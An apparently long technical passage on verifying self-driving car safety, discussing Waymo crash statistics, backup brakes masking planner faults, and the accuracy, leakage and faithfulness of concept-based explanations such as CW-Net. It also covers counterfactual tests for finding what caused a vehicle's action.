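The figure for human drivers includes an allowance for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this allowance, Waymo would still have roughly 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

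The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation for insurers, independently reached a similar conclusion. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, the study covered 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes, but in Austin the crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

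Many of the crashes that remain were probably not Waymo's fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

Large amounts of varied driving also limit how much masking is possible. Waymo's cars were in nine crashes that injured cyclists, where human drivers would have had about 65. If the planner ignored every cyclist, the backup layers would have had to prevent collisions with almost all of them, at many speeds and in different light. That is possible, but much less plausible than a backup working 23 times on a track.

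Critics raise a version of the masking problem in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). They argue that comparing expensive new robotaxis with the average car, which may be old, mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. This doesn't fit Waymo's figures very well, because its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and ordinary emergency brakes are mainly meant for obstacles ahead. Still, crash totals don't measure how much each part of Waymo's system contributed.

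### What a good crash record leaves out

A good safety record in one set of conditions is weak evidence of safety in another. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, and Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that it hardly ever snows where the cars operate and that the comparison does not adjust for the time of day.

Local crash statistics can miss a fault that the company already knows about. Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026 to improve how its cars handled roadworks. Phoenix was one of the cities affected, but *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that federal crash data contained no Waymo incidents related to freeway construction there.

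The problem returned in November. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three driverless Waymos entered a construction zone on the 5th and another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles the next day. California banned the cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

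The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026) describes another gap, a software defect that led some cars to drive into flooded roads and prompted a recall of about 3,800 cars in May.

A fleet-wide average can hide such faults. If a new condition makes up 0.1% of all miles and is 50 times as dangerous as the rest, the overall crash rate rises by only about 5%. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is based on about 180 crashes, and chance alone would shift that count by around 7%, which is more than the rise caused by the new condition.

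Some dangerous driving never leads to a crash. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) points out that the IIHS study leaves out Waymos passing school buses and blocking emergency vehicles. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* cites a CNN analysis that found hundreds of alleged incidents involving robotaxis, including running red lights and coming within inches of pedestrians. Waymo called the incidents involving its cars largely isolated. Nobody can use these reports to compare robotaxis fairly with human drivers without knowing how often humans do the same things, but engineers can investigate each one.

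### What to record besides the outcome

To find masked faults, a team needs to record the path the planner proposed, the path the car followed, the component that commanded the brakes, and the remaining margin. The example below shows these records for two hypothetical stops from 10 m/s, using the backup brake assumed in the earlier braking example.

| Record | Planner accounts for the cyclist | Planner ignores the cyclist |
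|---|---|---|
| Proposed path | Stops 2 m short | Continues through the cyclist |
| Path followed | Stops 2 m short | Stops 0.75 m short |
| Source of brake command | Planner | Backup brake |
| Shortest time to collision | 1.4 s | 0.4 s |

The proposed path is most useful when recorded with perception's list of detected objects, because a program can then check whether the path runs through any of them. Comparing the proposed path with the path followed is a weaker test, because a guardrail like that of Heim and colleagues changes good paths as well as bad ones.

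Storing the planned paths is unlikely to be an obstacle. An eight-second path with ten points per second, four numbers per point and four bytes per number takes up 1,280 bytes. At ten paths per second, that is about 46 megabytes per hour.

Some vehicles already record when their automatic emergency braking activates. In *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations*, Gong and Wang (2026) used signals from the internal networks of Volvo buses to find 123 such events. They classified 63 as false alarms. In 21 of these the time to collision was too long to justify braking, in another 21 the driver did not brake within 1.2 seconds, and in the remaining 21 both were true.

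The driver's reaction is a doubtful test of whether emergency braking was justified, because a distracted driver also fails to brake, and that is when an emergency brake is most useful. In a self-driving car, the planner's proposed path is a better test. If following it would have caused a collision, the backup was right to act and the planner should be investigated.

The remaining safety margin can reveal a fault that no backup had to correct. If a software update reduces the typical gap to cyclists from 1.5 metres to 0.9, the collision count may stay at zero even though the car now has less room to avoid a cyclist who wobbles.

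Component records reveal a bad path but not a good path chosen for a bad reason. Pomerleau's network, which steered by the grass, would have proposed sensible paths and needed no corrections until it reached the bridge.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, gives companies a way to act on such records. It asks a company to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. A safety performance indicator attaches a measurement and a threshold to a claim in that argument. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is wrong or at least in doubt, even if nobody was hurt.

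For example, a safety case might claim that the planner relies on the backup brake in no more than one of every 1,000 encounters with cyclists. The indicator would be the measured share of encounters in which the backup had to act. On Motional's test track, a few tests would have cast doubt on such a claim.

Indicators of this kind also need much less data than collision counts. For example, the car with the decent planner and the weak backup has a planner failure in one of every 100 encounters and hits a cyclist in one of every 1,000. A team would need 299 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one planner failure, but 2,995 for the same chance of seeing a collision.

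The main weakness is that somebody has to think of a claim before an indicator can check it. If no one had written down that the planner receives cyclists as input, no indicator would have checked it. A broad claim, such as a limit on all backup activations per 1,000 miles, partly avoids this problem because the backup brakes whatever caused the bad plan. Companies also need to choose thresholds before they see the results, or they will be tempted to set them wherever the car passes.

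Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University who helped write UL 4600, believes companies' safety dashboards can serve as public relations and play down rare cases and minor incidents, according to Infobae.

### What the rules require

US rules concentrate on crashes. A 2021 federal order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Waymo describes the threshold as any physical contact that results, or allegedly results, in property damage, injury or death. Many reported crashes are therefore minor. In 41% of the crashes Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph.

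The order is less useful for comparing companies. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that most do not disclose their mileage, so researchers cannot calculate their crash rates. IIHS also had to discard about a quarter of the reports because they were duplicates, described events off public roads or did not describe real crashes.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems in cars with a driver, goes a little further. It requires a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or starts an emergency manoeuvre. The log would show that an emergency manoeuvre had started, but the regulation does not require it to include the path the planner had proposed.

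The American order requires a company to report a crash in which its robotaxi scratches a parked car at walking pace. If the backup brake stops the robotaxi 75 centimetres from a cyclist whom the planner had ignored, the company doesn't have to report it, because there was no crash.

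## Concept layers: explanations built into the planner

Component records do not show why a planner chose its path. Kenny and colleagues tried to reveal this with the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which computes the planner's final choice from a handful of numbers with names such as "close to cyclist".

### How CW-Net chooses a path

The team started from a planner without named concepts. It receives a description s of the scene from perception. A generator G proposes 146 candidate paths, 143 of them smooth paths to points along the route and three from a network pretrained to predict traffic. That network also serves as the scene encoder H, which condenses the scene into a list of numbers, h. A second encoder E combines h with each path τᵢ to give another list of numbers, zᵢ. Finally, a reward layer R turns each zᵢ into a single reward, which is higher for paths that look more like human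 driving. The planner picks

τ̂ = argmax R(E(h, τᵢ))

which means the path with the highest reward.

The numbers in zᵢ have no names, so nobody can read a reason from them. CW-Net replaces R with two new parts. A classifier C turns zᵢ into one score per named concept, and a new reward layer R′ ranks the paths from those scores alone:

τ̂ = argmax R′(C(E(h, τᵢ)))

Every candidate path gets its own scores, and the dashboard displays those of the chosen path.

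Kenny and colleagues trained two versions.

| Version | Scenes | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| First | 500,000 | Turning left, turning right, going straight, stopped, slow, approaching a stopped vehicle, at an intersection, within 3 m of another vehicle |
| Second | 3,000,000 | Stopped, slow (1–2 m/s), fast (over 2 m/s), and close to a stop sign, traffic light, pedestrian or cyclist; at an intersection, following a vehicle, in a pick-up and drop-off zone |

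With 146 paths per scene, the first version had 73 million training examples and the second had 438 million. The first produced the phantom stop beside the traffic cone, and the second drove in the cyclist tests. Neither could have displayed both "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist".

### Two losses and a frozen planner

Training minimises the average of two errors:

L = ½ (L_concept + L_trajectory)

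L_concept compares the scores with labels for the type of scene using cross-entropy, which gives a large loss for confident mistakes. If a scene has the label "close to cyclist", a score of 0.9 gives a loss of −ln 0.9, or about 0.1, while a score of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

L_trajectory penalises R′ for ranking a different path above the one the original planner chose. The target is the planner's choice, not the human driver's, so CW-Net also learns to copy the planner's mistakes.

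Kenny and colleagues trained only C and R′ and froze G, H and E. This avoids retraining the whole planner but limits the classifier to the information already in zᵢ.

The copying worked. Kenny and colleagues give these results in their preprint for 2,986 simulated scenes from nuPlan, a large planning benchmark.

| Situation | Progress compared with a human: CW-Net / original | Drives without an at-fault collision: CW-Net / original |
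|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | 94.0% / 93.9% | 90.9% / 90.9% |
| Slowing from high speed | 99.0% / 99.0% | 94.5% / 94.3% |
| Starting from a standstill | 74.1% / 73.6% | 80.7% / 80.3% |

They report a difference of less than 1% on every measure. In the preprint, two distances from the human path, both for standing starts, differ by 1.1% and 1.3%, but in CW-Net's favour. The claim that the concept layer did not harm the driving is therefore sound. This does not show that the concepts are accurate, because R′ could match the old planner even if the concept scores measured something other than what their names suggest.

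### Reading concepts without using them

Kenny and colleagues also built a simpler variant in which the original reward layer R still chooses the path. The classifier receives the same zᵢ in parallel, but its scores go only to the dashboard, so disconnecting the classifier would not change how the car drives.

A passenger could not tell the two designs apart, but their displays are different kinds of evidence. Suppose the display reads 97% for "close to another vehicle". In the main design, that number was an input to the choice. In the parallel variant, it shows that something in zᵢ correlates with being close to a vehicle, but R may not have used that information. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that the parallel variant may be less faithful.

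The team used this variant for one of its three main track cases, in which the car got stuck beside parked vehicles. The design itself did not link the score to the stops in that case, so the link had to come from the team's road test.

### What the faithfulness claim covers

Kenny and colleagues' claim that the main design is causally faithful depends on R′ receiving only the concept scores. But the claim covers one step in a longer chain, and the car's behaviour can originate before or after that step.

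The backup brake comes after CW-Net. In the cyclist tests, the scores applied to a planned path that the car did not complete because the brake intervened. CW-Net has no concept for the brake and receives no signal from it, so even perfect scores could not have identified the brake as the reason for the stop. The same applies to the Lab2Car guardrail.

The path generator runs before the candidate paths are scored, so if every path brakes, the car brakes whatever the scores are. Something like this seems to have happened in a fourth case, which Kenny and colleagues describe only briefly in their preprint. The car braked for no visible reason while "approaching stopped vehicle" was active, much as it did beside the cone. They traced the braking to a failure in the generator, so the displayed concept was not the cause. They left the case out of their results but noted that the explanation had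 ultimately helped them find the failure.

The cone stop is therefore the only one of the four cases in which a concept that influenced the choice of path also appears to match the reason for the car's behaviour. Even then, the preprint acknowledges that CW-Net can show that the scene resembles training scenes with a stopped vehicle, but not what makes it resemble them.

### How accurate the concepts are

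Kenny and colleagues tested the classifier on the 5% of the data they had held out from training. Precision is the share of a concept's activations that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases in which it activates. F1 combines them as 2PR / (P + R), so it is high only if both are. On average, precision was 23%, recall was 77% and F1 was 0.31, but scores varied widely across concepts.

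| Concept | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 73% | 93% | 0.82 |
| Fast | 49% | 86% | 0.63 |
| Approaching a stopped vehicle | 20% | 89% | 0.33 |
| Close to another vehicle | 10% | 81% | 0.17 |
| Close to a pedestrian | 3% | 84% | 0.07 |
| Following another vehicle | 2% | 84% | 0.04 |
| Close to a cyclist | 0% | 42% | 0.00 |

Scores are best for the car's own speed, which is easy to tell from a candidate path. They are poor for other road users, whom a safety driver would care about most. Concepts typically activate in most cases where they apply, but also in a great many where they don't.

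Low precision is partly due to rarity. If the car is close to a pedestrian in 0.5% of scenes, a precision of 3% means that a pedestrian is six times as likely as usual to be close when the score is active. The score is therefore informative, but a driver who sees "close to pedestrian: 90%" will take it to mean much more.

The team's headline accuracy of 54% deserves little weight. Accuracy equals the average of precision and recall, to within rounding, in all 13 rows of the preprint that list all three. Ordinary accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, would not follow that pattern.

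The same percentage can also mean different things for different concepts. In later work on public roads, Kenny and colleagues counted "approaching stopped vehicle" as active above 50%, but "close to another vehicle" only above 94%, so a reading of 80% would count as active only for the first.

Evidence from the road is mixed. In their preprint, Kenny and colleagues found higher scores for turning in a car park and for going straight on a large test track, and reasonably took this as a sign that the concepts reflect the surroundings. The later paper reports no meaningful change in the distribution of scores between the private tests and public roads in Las Vegas, and presents this as evidence of robustness. These arguments conflict, because scores that reflect the surroundings ought to change when a car moves from a test track to city traffic.

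### What a silent concept proves

In the cyclist tests, the clue was a score that stayed below 1%. How strong a clue this is depends on how often the score would be that low anyway.

Suppose that a driver starts with a 10% suspicion that the planner ignores cyclists. If it does, assume that the score stays low 99% of the time. If the planner does take cyclists into account, the score stays low only when the classifier misses one, which happens with probability 1 − r, where r is the recall. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the planner ignores cyclists, given a silent score, is

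0.1 × 0.99 / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × (1 − r))

| Recall when the planner accounts for cyclists | Suspicion after one silent test |
|---|---|
| 90% | 52% |
| 42% | 16% |
| 2% | 10% |

One silent test raises a mild suspicion to a probability above 50% if the detector is good, but barely changes it if the detector is very poor, because the driver should then expect silence whether or not the suspicion is correct.

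Repeating the test helps little when the detector has low recall. If the tests were independent, at 90% recall two silent tests would raise the suspicion to 92%, but at 2% recall 23 silent tests would raise it only to 12%. Repeated approaches to a cyclist on one track are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

The middle row uses the 42% recall that Kenny and colleagues measured for cyclists, which is not quite the right number because the formula requires the recall of a planner that receives cyclists as input. They apparently measured theirs on the planner that did not. If so, the score must have been responding to something else that accompanies cyclists in the recordings, such as busy streets. That might explain why it activated in 42% of recorded cyclist scenes and never on the track.

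Hitting a cyclist is so serious that a 10% suspicion is enough to justify caution, with or without the dashboard. But the low score could justify much more suspicion only if someone had already shown that the score rises for cyclists when the planner is working properly.

### Is an inaccurate concept still useful?

Kenny and colleagues reply that concepts with low accuracy are "often particularly useful". If the planner's internal numbers do not separate red lights from green ones, the classifier cannot separate them either, and the car may misbehave at lights for the same reason. In the preprint, they went further, claiming that poor separation would "never be an issue" for explainability.

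The cyclist case fits this reply, because the cyclist score was useless and the planner did lack cyclists. But a useless score may not always mean the planner has a gap. "Following another vehicle" had an F1 of only 0.04, yet the planner avoided at-fault collisions in about 91% of lane-following drives, which would be hard to do without using the vehicle ahead.

Besides too few training scenes with cyclists, Kenny and colleagues' preprint suggested an ineffective focal loss as a possible cause of the low cyclist score. Focal loss is a version of cross-entropy that gives more weight to harder examples. In its usual form, it multiplies each example's cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. With γ = 2, an example at p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its weight, while one at p = 0.1 keeps 81%. This is meant to keep thousands of easy scenes without cyclists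 from outweighing the few scenes with them. If it fails, the classifier can learn to predict "no cyclist" every time, even if zᵢ contains all the information it needs.

An engineer could tell these causes apart by training a second classifier directly on perception's object list, with the same labels and loss. If the second classifier recognises cyclists and C does not, the information is lost between the object list and zᵢ. If both fail, the problem is more likely to be the labels or the loss.

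The team also expects better-trained planners to separate concepts more cleanly. That seems plausible, but accurate concept scores can still mislead if they encode information beyond the concepts they are named after.

### Concept leakage

CW-Net draws on concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then compute the answer from them alone. The best-known weakness of these models is leakage, where a concept's score carries information beyond the concept.

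Suppose the "close to cyclist" score is 2% on an open road and 4% when a van blocks the lane. A driver would take both scores to mean there is no cyclist. But if the reward layer learns that 4% goes with a blocked lane, it can use the cyclist score to brake for the van. The score then does cause the braking, but its name wrongly suggests that the car braked for a cyclist.

A small experiment by Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, shows how easily this happens. They trained a network to give images of handwritten digits two scores, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using images that contained no 4s or 5s, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. Its accuracy should have been 50%, the same as guessing, but it was 69%.

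This happens because a score measures how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and different digits lie at different distances. The researchers trained the first network before introducing the odd-or-even task, so its training did not reward it for encoding the answer.

Training both parts together adds that incentive. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model only two of the three concepts that determined the correct answer. A network given the true yes-or-no values of those two scored 0.875 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The jointly trained model scored 0.999 because its two concept scores also carried information about the missing concept. Adding a spare, unnamed unit to hold that information did not stop the leak.

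*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the answer, c the true yes-or-no concepts, ĉ the scores and H the remaining uncertainty. It measures how much the scores help someone who already knows the true concepts. Without leakage, they would not help at all.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, identify four main causes:

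- training that puts too little weight on getting the concepts right
- scores that can hold more than the concept needs, such as a probability for a yes-or-no fact
- a set of concepts too small for the task
- a final layer too simple to learn how the answer depends on the concepts

When they removed concepts from the training data, leakage rose in 14 of the 15 kinds of model they compared. Giving the concepts more weight reduced leakage but never eliminated it. They also describe a check in which a person corrects a wrong concept score by hand and sees whether the answer improves. In a leaky model it may not, because the correction also removes the information hidden in the score.

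Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the standard design does not prevent a unit that predicts a concept from encoding other information as well. They add a training penalty that pushes each unit to keep only information relevant to its own concept.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues, by contrast, that some leakage is harmless, and often necessary when the set of concepts is incomplete. That is a fair point when the main goal is accuracy, but it is less reassuring for a driver reading a dashboard, who has only the concept names to go by.

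### Does CW-Net leak?

Kenny and colleagues do not measure leakage, but their design and results suggest that CW-Net leaks a good deal.

The main evidence is that the concepts are too coarse to distinguish between candidate paths. They describe types of scene, and every candidate path belongs to the same scene. If the car is at an intersection, that label applies to all 146 paths. A classifier that matched such labels perfectly would give every path the same scores, and R′ would have no basis for choosing between them.

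Steering and speed could reasonably differ from path to path, but the first version has only three steering concepts and two speed concepts. That gives six combinations for 146 paths, an average of about 24 paths each, and the labels would not separate a gentle stop from a slightly firmer one.

Yet R′ chooses well between them. The preprint lists a "ranker accuracy" of 94% for the first version and 95% for the second, apparently the share of scenes in which CW-Net picked the original planner's path. The exact values of the scores must therefore carry the fine differences between paths.

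The two versions also did equally well with quite different concepts, and the second has none for steering. Parisini and colleagues describe a similar result in another type of concept model, which classified birds essentially as well after losing up to 90% of its concepts. If the choice of names hardly affects performance, then performance probably depends mostly on something other than the names.

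Driving was unchanged even though some concepts were inaccurate, which is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. If the reward layer relied on "close to pedestrian" being accurate, the car should drive badly, because 97% of that concept's activations are false. R′ may have learned to compensate for those errors, or it may depend mostly on the speed concepts, which were fairly accurate.

Some of this may be harmless. A score of 70% for "slow" could mean that a path is fairly slow, which is a natural extension of the name. The names are also not arbitrary, since the car tended to lose speed when the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose above 50%.

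Engineers could settle much of this in simulation by rounding every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches R′. If the car still drove normally, the named concepts would be enough. If it no longer chose sensibly, its decisions must have depended on detail that the names do not describe. Engineers could also set "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero during a phantom stop and see whether CW-Net picks a path that keeps the car moving.

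### When concepts swap meanings

A concept can also come to stand for the wrong thing altogether, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. This mostly affects models that have a fixed rule linking concepts to actions but few or no labels for the concepts.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives a driving example in which the rule is to stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A model that labels both as "pedestrian" would stop every time it should, so its training error would be zero, even though it had never learned to recognise a red light as a red light.

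This can happen with real images. BDD-OIA is a set of driving scenes with four possible actions and 21 concepts that explain them. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) reports 16,000 frames in the BDD-OIA training set. According to *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), models can confuse pedestrians with red lights in BDD-OIA because both mean "stop" in every training example.

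That benchmark suite includes an autonomous ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. This case would expose the confusion, because a model that labels pedestrians as red lights would treat them as something it may drive through.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, fix each concept's meaning with a few labelled examples. Their model averages its internal numbers for each concept's examples into a prototype, then assigns each new image to the nearest prototype. On a puzzle with handwritten digits, a single labelled example per concept raised concept F1 from 4% to 96%. They also report significant improvements on BDD-OIA.

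CW-Net has a label for every concept in every training scene, which should prevent a wholesale swap. But those labels are expensive, and Kenny and colleagues suggest learning a larger set of concepts without them.

Other driving researchers have looked for ways to get labels with less effort. *Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (2023) was an early attempt to predict driving commands through a concept bottleneck. Peng (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability in Autonomous Driving Models*, added a concept layer to a pretrained driving network and generated most of the labels automatically, using vision models that locate and outline objects in each frame. The network stayed as accurate as before or improved slightly. As with CW-Net, that result does not show that the concepts mean what their names suggest.

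### Finding concepts inside a finished network

Two studies from 2026 work in the opposite direction. They search a trained planner for features first and name them afterwards, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a small extra network that rewrites the planner's internal numbers x as

x ≈ Dz

where D is a learned dictionary of features and z records how active each one is. Training keeps most of z at zero, so only a limited number of features describe any one situation. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the scenes that activate it most.

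Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, did this with two end-to-end planners, GTRS and iPad. GTRS scores every candidate path separately for collisions, progress, obeying traffic lights and so on, so they could trace each feature's influence on each score. Features for "car ahead" affected the collision scores much more when the candidate path led into that car, as they should.

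One of these features also influenced the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to GTRS using a close vehicle in front as a clue about the light, because such a vehicle often means there is a junction. This looks like the shortcut of following the car ahead through the lights, this time found inside the network.

They also found that removing iPad's rear camera made no difference to its features, so the planner was apparently ignoring it.

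Motzkus and Bernhard then switched off three features in GTRS, and its overall benchmark score rose from 0.496 to 0.593. It stayed on the road and avoided collisions more often, but made less progress. The result is promising, but the choice of autoencoder alone moved the score between 0.418 and 0.552 among designs of the same type, and the untouched planner scored 0.524. They also picked the three features for their influence on the scores rather than for what they represented, so the gain shows that the method can improve a planner, but not what was wrong with it.

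In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a planner with a single front camera and measured what its features respond to. They ran 9,000 images through it, pairing each with three route commands and two histories of the car's motion. The route, the motion and their combination accounted for 67% of the variation in the features. The image accounted for 14% by itself and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs.

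The planner uses its camera, but its features depend more on where the car is heading and how it has been moving. Exactly how much each input matters depends on how different the chosen routes and histories were.

They also tested whether features do what their names suggest. They edited a red light, a stop sign or a pedestrian into an image, found features that responded, then amplified each one directly to see whether the planner braked harder. The direction of the effect matched in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation between the two effects was 0.17, so one explains only about 3% of the variation in the other. A feature that responds to red lights is therefore quite likely not what makes this planner stop for them.

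When features are discovered, nobody has to decide in advance what to look for, but this would have been a drawback in the cyclist case. With no cyclists in its input, Motional's planner would have had no true cyclist feature to find, and an engineer reading a list of 256 features could easily fail to notice that one was missing. CW-Net's dashboard had a line labelled "close to cyclist", so the driver could notice that it stayed near zero.

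## Changing the scene to test what caused the action

A concept's score can rise whenever a car stops, even if the concept did not cause the stop. A counterfactual test checks a suspected cause by changing one thing in the scene or the system and seeing whether the action changes.

The tester names the suspected cause and predicts what the car will do without it. They then change only that cause and compare the action and internal readings with those from the original run. Pfungst tested Hans this way when he stopped the horse from seeing the questioner.

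Light, traffic and the car's exact approach vary between runs on a road, so one run is rarely enough to test a cause. Suppose a car stops at a certain spot on 80% of approaches, and the team removes an object it suspects is the cause. If the object has no effect, the car still has a 20% chance of driving through on the next run, but only a 0.8% chance of driving through three times in a row.

### The traffic cone

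When Kenny and colleagues removed the traffic cone that the safety driver had blamed for the phantom stops, the car stopped in the same place and "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked again.

To measure how alike the two stops were, they aligned the recordings in time and calculated the distance between them,

d = √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the readings at matching moments. Identical recordings have a distance of zero. The distance was 7.37 for the concept's score and 1.6 for the car's speed, compared with an average of more than 200 for random events.

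This is good evidence that the same thing happened twice. But the comparison with random events exaggerates how closely the two stops match, because any two stops at one spot will look more alike than two random moments of driving. Comparing the pair with ordinary stops elsewhere would have been a harder test.

The result shows that the cone wasn't necessary for the stop. It could still have had an effect, because removing it would change nothing if the cone and the phantom vehicle were each enough to stop the car. The team could have tested this by putting the cone on a stretch of road where the car normally drove without stopping.

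The test also does not show why the planner registered a vehicle there. Something else at that spot, such as the shape of the kerb or an error in the map, would still have been present on the second run, and so would a fault in the path generator, like the one that caused the phantom stop Kenny and colleagues left out of their results. If some of the stored candidate paths kept the car moving and the planner scored them below a stop, the generator did not cause the stop.

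In their preprint, Kenny and colleagues wrote that removing the cone confirmed the phantom-vehicle explanation. The *Nature* paper says only that the test supported the explanation, which is fairer.

### The parked cars

In the other case, the car repeatedly stopped just before a pickup and drop-off zone, next to some parked vehicles. The driver thought the zone was causing the stops, but the dashboard showed a high score for "close to another vehicle". The driver took over, moved the car farther from the parked vehicles and switched self-driving back on. The score fell and the car drove off.

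This counts against the driver's explanation, because the zone was still there. But moving the car changed its position in the lane, its distance from the kerb and probably its angle, as well as its distance from the parked vehicles. The software also started afresh. Learned planners sometimes keep a car stopped because it is already stopped, so the restart alone might have been enough to get it moving.

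A simple control would have been to switch self-driving off and on again without moving the car. A cleaner version of the main test would have been to drive the parked vehicles away and leave the test car where it was. In simulation, an engineer can delete the parked vehicles from the object list.

Kenny and colleagues also compared the score with the car's speed across 5,545 data points and found that the fitted relationship accurately predicted when the car stopped and started in this case. This is only a correlation, and a low speed may itself raise the score, since cars are often close to others when they stop. The score came from the display-only variant of CW-Net, so it could not have caused the stop.

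The high score was weak evidence because the concept had low precision and the preprint describes a large bias towards predicting it. The drop in the score when the car moved was more informative, but any of the other changes could have caused it.

### Why removing the cyclist would have misled the team

Removing the cyclist, the obvious counterfactual test, would not have revealed that the planner was ignoring cyclists. The car would have driven on, and the team would have concluded that it had been stopping for the cyclist. In a sense it had, but only because the cyclist triggered the backup brake, which reacts to an imminent collision.

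| What the tester compares | With the cyclist | Without the cyclist | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole car, sound planner | Stops | Drives on | The cyclist matters |
| Whole car, planner that ignores cyclists | Stops | Drives on | The cyclist matters |
| Planned path, sound planner | Stops short | Continues | The cyclist matters |
| Planned path, planner that ignores cyclists | Continues through the cyclist | Continues | The cyclist makes no difference |

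The first two rows are identical, so repeating the track test would not distinguish the two planners, however many times it was run. The tester has to compare the planned paths, or switch off the backup in simulation and see whether the car hits the cyclist.

The comparison should also use the same moment, before the backup brakes, with the same speed and history. Once the backup has braked, the planner's next path starts from a lower speed, so a tester who looks at the path half a second late may think the planner was slowing down for the cyclist.

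Motional's planner received no cyclists as input, so deleting the cyclist from perception's list would have left the planned path exactly the same. A planner that receives cyclists but gives them little weight would usually change its path at least slightly. An identical path in several different scenes would therefore have pointed to a missing input.

### Removing objects one at a time

When nobody knows which object caused an action, a program can test each one. In *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, Li, Chan and Chen (2020) trained a model to predict from about one second of video whether the driver would go or stop. For each predicted stop, the program removed one tracked road user at a time and ran the model again. It then picked the road user whose removal made the model most confident of "go".

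They compared these choices with people's labels of what had made the real driver stop or swerve.

| Labelled cause | Random choice | Highest object attention | Pixel attention, then removal | Removal of every object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing vehicle | 15.1% | 36.5% | 41.9% | 43.0% |
| Crossing pedestrian | 7.1% | 21.2% | 21.5% | 27.0% |
| Parked vehicle | 6.4% | 20.1% | 34.6% | 39.8% |
| Congestion | 5.5% | 8.9% | 62.7% | 81.0% |

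The percentages are averages over ten standards for how closely the chosen box must match the labelled one, which makes the results look a bit worse than they are. Even on the loosest standard, the method found the right pedestrian in only 36% of 84 test images.

Some of those misses may be useful, because the labels record what made the human stop, while the removal test shows what makes the model stop. If the model is reacting to the wrong car and the test correctly identifies that car, the result appears as an error in this table, even though it is what someone looking for shortcuts would most want to find.

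The model also has to handle the hole left by a removed object. Li and colleagues trained it to do this by removing random objects from scenes in which the driver kept going, reasonably assuming that the driver would still have gone without them. This raised the score for pedestrians from 18.9% to 27.0% and for parked vehicles from 24.7% to 39.8%.

Testing by removing one object fails when there are two sufficient reasons to stop. If a car is waiting behind another car at a red light, the light is still a reason to stop after the car in front is deleted. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) give the example of two pedestrians who both block the road. Removing either one alone has no effect, so the test wrongly suggests that neither matters.

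Li and colleagues' model had the opposite problem with a group of pedestrians. It gave every pedestrian a high score, although the car should still have stopped if any one of them were removed. Li and colleagues suspected that erasing one person also degraded the model's information about the people nearby. When they painted pedestrians out of the image by hand, the scores fell, as they should have.

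Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 road users form 190 pairs and more than a million groups. A quicker check is to remove everyone and then put each road user back alone. Either of the two pedestrians would then stop the car. This check misses causes that work only together, such as two parked vans that leave too narrow a gap, so it makes sense to also try removing each road user from the full scene.

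Roelofs and colleagues, from Google and Waymo, deleted irrelevant road users from driving scenes and measured how this changed the errors of models that predict where the self-driving car will go. Five people labelled each scene, and a road user counted as relevant if at least one of them thought it could influence the driver. On average, only 13% of road users were relevant. Deleting the rest typically changed the prediction error by 25% to 38% of its original value, or 0.07 to 0.23 metres.

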